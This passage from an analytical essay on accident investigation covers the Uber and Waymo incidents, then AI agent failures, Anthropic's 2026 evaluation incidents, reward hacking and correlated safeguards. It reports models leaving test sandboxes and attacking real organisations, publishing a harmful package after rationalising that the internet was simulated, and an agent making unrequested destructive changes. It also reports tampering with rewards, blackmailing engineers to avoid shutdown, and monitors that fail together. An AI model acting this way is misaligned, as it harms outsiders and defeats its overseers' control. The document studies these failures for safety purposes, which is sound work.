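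The discarded positions and the missing goal resulted from rules that engineers had chosen, although classifiers like this one are usually learned from data. The car was dangerous while working as designed, a type of hazard that ISO 21448 covers, and the software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

The triggering condition was also foreseeable. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing the road away from designated crossings. The company trained them for this hazard on a closed course with motorised dummies but did not provide for it in its software.

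Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and none of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in the NTSB's count involved a car hitting a pedestrian. By the 3/n rule, that record would put the chance of hitting someone below about 1 in 17,000 trips for the software and the people watching it combined. Like the Therac-20's safety record, it did not show how safe the software would be on its own.

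### The missing safeguards

The Volvo came from the factory with its own system for detecting pedestrians and braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but the finding is believable because she had nearly reached safety. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites a police calculation that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet, so slowing the car slightly earlier could have given her time to get clear. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and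 worked out with Volvo which system's commands should take priority. Because the conflict could be solved, the original decision looks more like a latent error than an unavoidable compromise.

Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each car, one watching the road and the other recording events on a laptop. Uber then made recording easier with a tablet and reduced the crew to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The operator, now alone, had to monitor a machine that required intervention only occasionally, the task Bainbridge had warned about.

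On the night of the crash, the operator's phone was streaming a television programme. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time that the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up 1 second before it. This was an active failure, and it broke Uber's ban on using phones. In the previous 11 months, Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking the ban through spot checks of cabin video, and had dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos.

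The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her less hard. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight as contributing factors. But better path prediction or Volvo's braking would probably have saved Herzberg too. So asking what would have prevented the crash gives no reason to rank the operator's failure above the others, even though it was the last and the easiest to see.

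### Inside Uber

Carl Macrae, who works on safety at Nottingham University Business School, analysed 48 documents to find out why so many safeguards were weak at the same time. The documents included the NTSB's files, Uber's safety reviews and press investigations. He grouped the sources of risk as structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or failed to learn) and cultural.

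Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Developers could test new software on public roads without passing a defined set of track tests. Arizona had no process for approving such trials.

Macrae relied more on the press for what people inside the company knew and valued. Reporters wrote that some near misses, including one in which a test car drove on the pavement, had waited days for review. An experienced manager had complained that the fleet was too large for the staff who analysed its data. Managers were also reportedly preoccupied with how many miles the cars drove themselves, which is a poor measure of how well they drive. Uber later accepted that this measure could create "perverse incentives". Like the hospitals with their cost predictions, the company used a convenient number in place of what it wanted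 to know.

According to the same reports, Uber introduced a target in November 2017 of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and removed emergency braking from the software a few days later. If so, concern for passengers' comfort may have made the car less likely to brake. The NTSB records only Uber's explanation about false alarms. Both explanations could be true, since a needless emergency stop is uncomfortable and dangerous, but the evidence for the comfort target is weaker.

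Macrae's categories help investigators look beyond the software, but they overlap. Macrae lists the one-second delay under structural risk because it let a small problem grow, and under technological risk because it smoothed the car's responses. The lack of any warning during that second is listed under organisational risk. An investigator who counted the headings would therefore count parts of the same design decision several times. Macrae calls the scheme provisional because it is based on one crash. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) applies it to AI in health care and adds sources of resilience, which can counter the risks.

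### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in the United States, where drivers must generally stop when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, began investigating after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November and filed a recall of about 3,000 vehicles in December.

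The violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that by late January 2026 the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 23 and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four in Austin since the update. Waymo replied that nobody had been hit and that its cars behaved better around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin.

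In ISO 21448's terms, the triggering condition was a stopped bus with its signals on, and the car had some insufficiency in recognising or responding to it. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo met the Austin district in December to discuss collecting data on different patterns of bus lights. The meeting might suggest gaps in the training data, but a badly chosen rule could produce the same behaviour.

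Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the NTSB's preliminary findings on a different kind of incident after the update, involving a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

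The assistant's answer was an active failure because it took effect almost at once, even though the assistant was over a thousand miles away. This is another case where timing is a better guide than distance to whether a failure is active. The design may also have had a latent condition, since one mistaken word was enough to send a correctly stopped car past a bus full of children. Retraining the car to recognise flashing lights would not remove that weakness.

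On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

Most of the failures to stop came after the update, so it did not end the problem, but it may still have had some effect. The school year was only about three months old when the update came, while the period since then includes most of a school year and the start of another. More cars on the road or closer attention from schools could also have raised the later count. To judge the update, NHTSA would need to compare the share of school bus encounters in which the cars failed to stop before and after it.

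## AI agents: an operator that was itself designed

The remote assistant who sent the Waymo car past the school bus was a person doing a job that other people had designed. When a company gives such a job to an AI agent, engineers have designed the operator too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a small accident involving an agent. In 2024 a user asked an agent to connect to another computer on his network and then walked away. The agent connected, then made changes that nobody had requested and left the computer unusable.

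The agent's commands did the damage immediately, so they were an active failure by Reason's test of timing. But the agent's tendency to carry on after finishing its task was a latent condition, because it came from training that the developers had completed long before the user typed anything.

Human operators also bring habits from their training, but an airline hires adults who already have common sense and mainly teaches them to fly. An AI developer's training produces nearly everything an agent does, including whether it stops when a task becomes strange.

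### Three readings of one accident

An investigator could treat the agent as a component, like the sensor in the boiler house's gas alarm. On this view, the user's request triggered a weakness in a product, and every failure by the agent is a failure by somebody who designed, trained or installed it. The remedy is for the developer to retrain the model, and for the supplier to restrict what it can do until then. This view fits the fact that thousands of customers may be running copies of the same model, all with the same tendency. But it explains little of what happened that afternoon. A user who leaves an agent unattended with control of his computer has contributed to the result. "Design failure" is also too broad a label to help the developer find which of its many choices to change.

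Someone trained in accident investigation might instead treat the agent as an operator that failed under poor conditions. The request did not say where to stop, the agent had more access than it needed, and nobody was watching it. The user can fix all of these conditions the same day by giving narrower instructions, granting fewer permissions, or requiring approval for each change.

Reason recommended this approach for people, arguing in his 2000 article that managers cannot change human nature but can change the conditions in which people work. The argument is weaker for AI agents, because developers can change an agent's nature as well. Treating the agent purely as an operator also encourages headlines about a rogue AI, which draw attention away from the company that made it. The agent would then take the blame for the company, much as a person takes the blame for a machine in what Elish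 calls a moral crumple zone.

The agent is more accurately described as both, with each description applying to a different time. The commands that damaged the computer were an active failure. The tendency behind them and the generous permissions were latent conditions, so both the developer and the user have something to fix. An investigator might count the same tendency twice, once against the agent and once against the developer, much as Uber's braking delay was counted under several headings in Macrae's scheme. Dating each item helps, because the tendency existed before the session in which the agent issued the commands.

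We can use these terms for AI agents even if we don't settle whether agents have intentions. Reason defined active failures as errors and violations, which require a plan or a rule to depart from. Agents have both in a modest sense, because people give them tasks and rules, and many agents write out a plan before they act.

In his 1997 book, Reason recommended asking whether another person with similar training would have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, it makes little sense to blame the individual. Investigators can usually only imagine the answer for a person, such as a pilot, but an agent's developer can test it by putting a different model in the same situation, or the same model in a slightly different one, and counting the results over hundreds of attempts.

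### System, context and cognition

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent accidents into three groups, drawing on methods such as HFACS, a classification that aviation investigators use for human error. One group, system factors, stays the same from one use to the next. It includes the training data, the feedback people give during training, the learning method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and the scaffolding (the ordinary code that passes text and commands between the model and its tools).

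Contextual factors belong to a particular task or setting. The task may be vague, a tool may not work, or the information may be false. A customer-service agent might usually give good advice based on a customer's past orders, but give generic advice whenever its requests to the order database fail.

Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handles the task, and Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. Suppose a company asks an agent to add payments to its website. The agent could overlook existing code that already does part of the job, or fail to understand that a subscription means charging the customer every month. It could choose a homemade card form when a safer one is available, or choose the safer form but leave out the code that handles errors. Ezell and colleagues stress that these are flaws in observable behaviour,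 and do not assume that the agent thinks like a person.

System factors are mostly latent conditions in Reason's sense, and cognitive errors are mostly active failures. Contextual factors don't fit clearly into either category. An agent may have needless access to someone's bank account for a year before it matters, whereas a database that stops responding at noon is a trigger. The framework sorts causes by where they are, so investigators have to add dates to show how long a weakness lasted.

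Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between system and context can be unclear. A reward function, the rule that calculates the score in training, is part of the system, but it also expresses what the task is for. They would let an investigator file it under either heading or both, whichever best helps find a remedy. That is sensible for repairing one agent but less helpful for statistics, because two investigators could file the same flaw differently.

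OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, is an example of a system factor. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault called sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company had changed how it used user feedback, memory and newer data. Ezell and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. If so, none of the changes was clearly a latent error, although the combination was a latent condition as soon as it existed. The lack of specific testing for sycophancy before release, which OpenAI later acknowledged, is easier to call a mistake.

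To diagnose such cases, investigators need logs of what the agent did, records of changes to the system, and details of its tools. Public databases of AI incidents rarely include this information because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. The companies that built the agents have it, so the most detailed accounts of agent failures come from them.

### The exercise that was online

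Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published such an account on 30 July 2026. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

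The evaluations were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model tries to break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Developers use them to find out how dangerous a model could be if misused. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online, and neither company knew.

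The open connection was a latent condition, and the false statement in the prompt made it more dangerous. The model's own developer had given it a reason to treat any real website it found as part of the test. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) advises evaluators to state which systems are in scope and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The recommended instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

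Monitoring was also limited. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had also switched off the safeguards that stop ordinary customers from using Claude for cyberattacks, to measure what the model could do without them. That decision was reasonable and not a latent error, but it meant that the safety of outside systems depended on the test machines being isolated.

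All six runs shared these conditions, but the triggers and the models' behaviour differed. The table shows these differences and includes some details that Anthropic published in September.

| Model | Trigger | What it did when signs of reality appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, and the fictional company shared its name with a real one that had a live website | Described the company as real, assumed it was part of the exercise, and continued |
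| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | A document in the exercise pointed towards a public library of software | Considered that the library might be real, concluded that it was simulated, and continued |
| An internal research model (one run) | The machine it was supposed to attack shut down automatically after 24 hours | Concluded that the internet was a replica and attacked other machines, but stopped after recognising a real company |

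The shared name is hard to classify as active or latent. Irregular chose it before the runs began, so strictly speaking it was also a latent condition, but it contributed to a trigger only when a model that had nothing left to try searched for the company.

The active failures were mistakes in Reason's sense, because the models carried out their plans but the plans were wrong. They were hardly violations, since the prompt contained no rule about staying inside the exercise. Mythos 5 came closest to a violation. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing a harmful software package would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet. It then concluded in writing that the internet was simulated, and published one. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

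According to the July account, Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage, obtaining several hundred rows of data from the real company's database. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by then had noticed anything. The earliest of these runs dated from April, so the open connection had gone undetected for about three months.

### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. The company reasoned that its models had followed their instructions while holding a false but arguably reasonable belief about where they were. It was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

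By the end of August, Anthropic was describing an operational failure and two alignment failures. The alignment failures were motivated reasoning, in which the models seemed to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The remedy for the operational failure was better test environments, but the alignment failures meant that Anthropic also had to change its models.

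Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, withdrew the company's July claim about what the models had believed, because that claim had relied on what the models wrote. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that the company's first search had missed, which brought the total to seven runs and four models. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

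The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. After accidentally making its target unreachable, the model tried to abandon the task with the command provided for that, but the command did not work because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times before the session ended, and between attempts it broke into an outsider's machine. A broken stop command is a clear example of a latent condition because the fault goes unnoticed until someone needs to use the command.

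For the other three incidents, Anthropic's researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed something in it, and had the model continue from there many times. They also showed individual pieces of evidence from the model's run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly said so only 1 per cent of the time.

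Stronger evidence that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. The researchers added such evidence just before the model committed to publishing the package. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. It gave up its original route only when a line stated outright that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays.

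Reminders worked for a short time. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 immediately before its next step to keep to the systems named in the task, it stopped in 90 per cent of replays, compared with 40 per cent when the same reminder came three steps earlier. An instruction at the start of a run of nearly 1,900 steps might have lost its effect long before the model needed it, though it might also have kept the model from starting to go outside those systems.

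Adding a record of the company's registration made no difference to Opus 4.7, because it already described the company as real. It acted against the company's system in about two-thirds of replays with or without the record. A notice saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23 per cent, and nearly all of those cases were limited to reading. A direct message forbidding access cut it to zero.

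Anthropic had given the internal research model too much credit in July. In replays that began where it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time. But when the researchers offered it a way to end an impossible task without penalty, it used it in every replay that began when its target went down.

Anthropic also carried out the substitution that Reason could only recommend, by having other models take the next step. When it put Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, neither ever went ahead. Mythos 5 itself held back only about 23 per cent of the time. In the internal research model's transcript, however, Opus 5 nearly always went ahead.

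Mythos 5 looks more like a faulty component, because other models behaved much better with the same evidence. A single sentence about permission stopped Opus 4.7, so it looks more like an operator with bad instructions. Neither description is complete, since a plain enough statement did deter Mythos 5 from its original course, and a better model than Opus 4.7 would have tried to find out whose website it was.

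The replays are limited in that the researchers used language models to classify most of the results and sometimes to imitate the outside systems. A model that continues another model's half-finished attack may also behave differently from one that started the task itself.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* summed up the September findings by saying that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". This fairly describes how the models got online, but it leaves out most of what Anthropic had learned about their behaviour once online.

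### When the connection was deliberate

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a separate case that helps show how much the misconfiguration mattered. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set an exercise for Mythos 5 and deliberately left internet access on, as was its usual practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

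An accidentally open connection cannot explain those nine runs, so they support Anthropic's move away from its July diagnosis. The test conditions still contributed. The model's safeguards were off again, and the institute has since stopped allowing internet access by default in such tests.

The two kinds of cause combine much as leaks and broken alarms did in the boiler house:

share of runs that harm outsiders ≈ c × b

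Here c is the share of runs with an open connection, and b is the share of those in which the model acts outside the exercise. In the institute's test, c was 1 and b was 9/43, or 21 per cent. If evaluators left the connection open in one run in 1,000, the same model would harm outsiders in about one run in 4,800. Evaluators can lower c by checking the connections, and developers can lower b by improving the model. The formula assumes that c depends only on the evaluators, so it fails for a model that can open a connection itself, as OpenAI's models did.

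Some evidence suggests that developers can reduce b. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. Most of the tasks could be completed only by leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside it in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. The sandbox was equally weak for all of them, so the improvement came from the models. It is less certain that the improvement would carry over to a real network, because Mythos 5.2 was more likely than earlier Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

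Nearly all this evidence comes from Anthropic. In September the company signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the four incidents, with access to staff and transcripts for an initial eight weeks. METR's findings do not seem to have appeared by early November, and two of its other publications are easily mistaken for them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on a company document, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. The other, published on 5 November, covers Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It is separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

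For now, the best reason to trust Anthropic's account is that the company revised it in a way that made its product look worse. It also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check at least that part.

### Rewards for the wrong thing

If a model's disposition is a latent condition, someone needs to find its source. Anthropic suspects the source is flawed training environments, in which a model can cheat or cannot complete the task without cheating. These flaws lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task.

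The environment described earlier gives a reward of 1 when a repaired program passes its tests. Suppose the model's honest repairs pass 20 per cent of the time, but in 1 per cent of attempts it alters the tests instead, which works 90 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, the 990 honest ones receive 198 rewards and the 10 dishonest ones receive 9. Cheating accounts for 1 per cent of the attempts but 4.3 per cent of the rewards.

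In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model learns to imitate its own rewarded attempts. The odds of cheating then change in each round as follows:

new odds = old odds × (success rate of cheating / success rate of honest work)

The ratio here is 0.9/0.2, so the odds of cheating are multiplied by 4.5 each round. Over five rounds, the share of attempts that involve cheating rises from 1 per cent to 4, 17, 48, 81 and then 95 per cent. Real training also increases cheating, but more gradually. If the task is broken and honest work never succeeds, the only successful attempts to imitate are those that cheat.

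Nobody at the developer wants this result. Someone wrote a test that a model could alter, or released a task with no solution, and training on it produced the result. The flaw in the training environment is a latent condition, and it creates a second latent condition in the model that remains after the environment is no longer used.

To find out whether a model that has learned to alter tests will also misbehave in other ways, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its own flawed environments. In each one, either a model had already exploited the flaw in real training or reviewers had found that a model could. The researchers then gave the model simulated cybersecurity tasks, including some based on the OpenAI incident and the British one. For comparison, they gave the same tasks to the model as it was before this training and to several released Anthropic models.

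The retrained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems, including some that belonged to outsiders. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward and gave dangerous advice about biological weapons to satisfy a grader. None of the comparison models misbehaved to the same degree. When a test had no obvious grader, the retrained model appeared to behave well. Its new tendency was therefore latent in a strict sense. A visible score triggered it, and a developer who tested the model only in ordinary conversation could have missed it.

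Anthropic reported in September that the retrained model carried out a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face in 38 per cent of runs, with a margin of error from roughly 26 to 52 per cent. Eight released models, including Mythos 5, never carried it out.

Mythos 5's score of zero complicates the explanation, because July's disclosure reported that the model had attacked real outsiders. The experiment therefore reproduces something closer to OpenAI's incident than to Anthropic's own. The tests were also simulations, in which another language model supplied every tool's responses. And because flawed tasks were concentrated in the 80 environments, the results don't show how much harm a few such tasks do among thousands of sound ones.

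The comparison with the earlier version of the model also can't separate the effect of more reinforcement learning from the effect of worse reinforcement learning. Training a copy for equally long on 80 sound environments would have done so. The released models partly serve as this control, because they had also received a great deal of reinforcement learning, presumably most of it on better tasks.

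Anthropic designed the study, built the models and judged the results. It also has an interest in the conclusion, since it credits its work on cleaning up training environments, including an audit that spring, for the better behaviour of its released models. But the company says that cheating in training is not the only cause of such problems, or even of these incidents.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a similar attempt with two openly available models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, which were trained on a large set of exploitable coding tasks and did not go on to severe misbehaviour. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute followed up an earlier Anthropic study and found some of the spread that Anthropic had reported.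 The effect seems to be real but to depend on the model or the training, in ways nobody has yet identified.

Anthropic searched its training records for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. It did find a suggestive pattern in about 0.025 per cent of training episodes, where the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the setting was simulated, often in tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. If the rewards were encouraging biased reasoning, one would expect its milder forms to become more common as training went on, but they did not.

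Harmful tendencies can also come from something developers left out. In fictional dilemmas, models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered whether faulty rewards had encouraged this, and concluded that the behaviour came largely from the model's initial training on text and that later training had failed to discourage it. Anthropic says that nearly all its alignment training at the time was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools.

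The chat examples were enough while people mainly used the models for conversation, but they became inadequate when customers began using the same models as agents, much as the warehouse's sprinklers did when the mattresses arrived. A developer who searched only for exploitable rewards would have missed this weakness.

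## Layered defences and the weaknesses they share

Developers who cannot be sure that training has removed every harmful tendency from a model usually put safeguards around it. They might filter its requests, restrict the files it can reach, monitor its actions and keep a person on call, hoping that one safeguard will catch what another misses. Writers on AI safety often illustrate this idea with Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each slice is a safeguard and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up.

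### Swiss cheese as advice

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recommends layered defences to AI companies as a principle of safe design. The layers include safety culture, red teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses), anomaly detection, information security and transparency. They should differ, so that the strengths of one make up for the weaknesses of another and no single measure has to be perfect.

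Similar advice is now common among AI companies. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, report that Google DeepMind appealed to defence in depth when discussing misuse in its 2025 paper on technical safety, and that OpenAI lists defence in depth as a core principle. They also quote the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". If no safeguard is reliable on its own, it makes sense to use several.

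Reason traced many of the holes to decisions by managers and designers. People tend to leave this out when they use the picture to recommend adding more layers. Hendrycks and colleagues list safety culture as one layer beside red teaming and information security, whereas in Reason's account an organisation's priorities affect every layer. A company that rushes its releases will probably give its red team less time, its security staff less money and its monitoring less attention. The text around the drawing discusses such pressures, including the launch culture before the Challenger disaster, but someone who remembers only the drawing will miss them.

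The advice to layer defences also seldom comes with figures for how much protection each layer adds, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

### What another layer is worth

Suppose a hazard must get past three layers, and each layer fails to stop it once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, so that one layer's failure makes another's no more likely, the chance that all three fail is

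0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each layer's failures have a common cause, such as a power cut, that disables all three layers at once. Engineers call this share β, and the beta-factor model built on it is the standard treatment of common-cause failures, according to Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. If p is how often each layer fails,

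chance that all three fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³

The first term is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. The second is less than one in a million, so it hardly matters. All three layers now fail together about once in 2,000 times, about 500 times as often as they would if they were independent. If the hazard arises once a day, that means an accident about every five and a half years instead of every 2,700.

The formula also shows which improvements are worth paying for.

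| Arrangement | All layers fail together about once in |
|---|---|
| Two layers | 1,700 |
| Three layers | 2,000 |
| Four layers | 2,000 |
| Three layers, each half as likely to fail | 4,000 |
| Three layers, with β cut from 5 to 1 per cent | 9,900 |

Adding a fourth layer barely improves safety, while removing most of the common cause makes the system nearly five times as safe. The 5 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the model is crude because a real common cause may disable two layers but not the third. Still, any common cause that can disable every layer limits the protection that further layers of the same sort can add.

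An upstream flaw can be a common cause of this kind. *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) divides the work of an AI system into areas such as prediction, detection and monitoring, and treats flaws in the data or the model as cutting across all of them. Engineers cannot fix such a flaw by repairing one part. For example, if a developer trains a model, its filter and its monitor on data that omits some kind of request, all three may mishandle requests of that kind.

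In each of two earlier cases, more than one defence failed for the same reason. CrowdStrike's tests missed the same fault because they all left out the same kind of input. In Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, a single misunderstanding with a contractor left the network open and made the prompt false.

Layers can also fail together without any shared flaw, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 5 per cent of cases are hard, and each layer misses a fifth of the hard cases and none of the rest. Each layer still misses one case in 100 overall, as before. Even if the layers fail independently within the hard cases, the chance that all three miss a case is 0.05 × 0.2³ = 0.0004, or one in 2,500. Someone who saw only the totals could easily mistake this for a common cause. But there is no shared flaw to remove, so the owner instead needs a layer that reliably catches the hard cases.

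### Programs that make the same mistakes

Ariane 5's backup computer failed with the main one because both ran the same program. One proposed solution, N-version programming, is to have several teams write their own programs from the same specification and choose each answer by vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 programmers at two universities, who worked without communicating. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures had been independent.

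Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of programmers. They varied the agent, the model and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program good enough to enter the main trial of a million test cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

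Most of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. The specification required the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Less often, the cause was ambiguity in the specification. Switching to a different agent or language did not reliably prevent the shared mistakes.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined. But the worst groups failed 419 times, presumably because at least two of their three programs contained the same mistake.

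In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Letting five programs vote raised average reliability from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, that share was only 24 per cent. Rewording the prompt made little difference. The programs' failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest number a program must accept, where a backup is most likely to be needed.

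### Models that agree when they are wrong

Different companies' models also make similar mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement may reflect questions with one tempting wrong answer. But more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable.

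Nogueira and colleagues found something closer to the opposite in programming, where the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. But Kim and colleagues counted matching wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs failed the same tests, so it is unclear whether better models will make safeguards more independent.

Shared errors matter most when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, and the markers accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. They therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. A developer who uses one model to check a closely related one adds less protection than an independent check would provide.

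Averaging the models' answers has limited value for the same reason. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. (A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly.) If n forecasters have errors of similar size and a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error to

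ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

of what it was for one forecaster. With three forecasters, this is 0.33 if their errors are independent but about 0.85 if ρ is 0.77. Consulting all three models is then worth about as much as consulting 1.2 independent ones.

Few studies have measured how often actual safeguards miss the same dangers. Yang compared language models that judge whether an agent's proposed action is dangerous. Two models that each missed 10.5 per cent of dangerous actions would both have missed the same action 1.1 per cent of the time if their errors were independent, but the measured figure was 5.2 per cent. When one model missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. A fixed set of written rules and one model together missed 1.3 per cent, close to the rate expected if their errors were independent.

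Yang's study is a single-author preprint. It used prepared examples, and nobody adapted their behaviour to get past the safeguards. In one of the three collections of examples, the rules and the models overlapped considerably more than in the other two. Yang also could not establish how much of the overlap between models was due to hard cases, as estimates ranged from 32 to 62 per cent depending on the method. The results are still a reason to combine safeguards that work in different ways.

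### Alignment techniques that share failure conditions

Dung and Mai asked whether alignment techniques fail independently or together. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, as often as a single technique would.

Dung and Mai considered seven techniques:

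- In human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
- In AI feedback, another model does the rating according to written principles.
- In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.
- In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- In representation engineering, researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty, and alter them.
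- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task among weaker models, and a stronger model learns from the combined result.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own.

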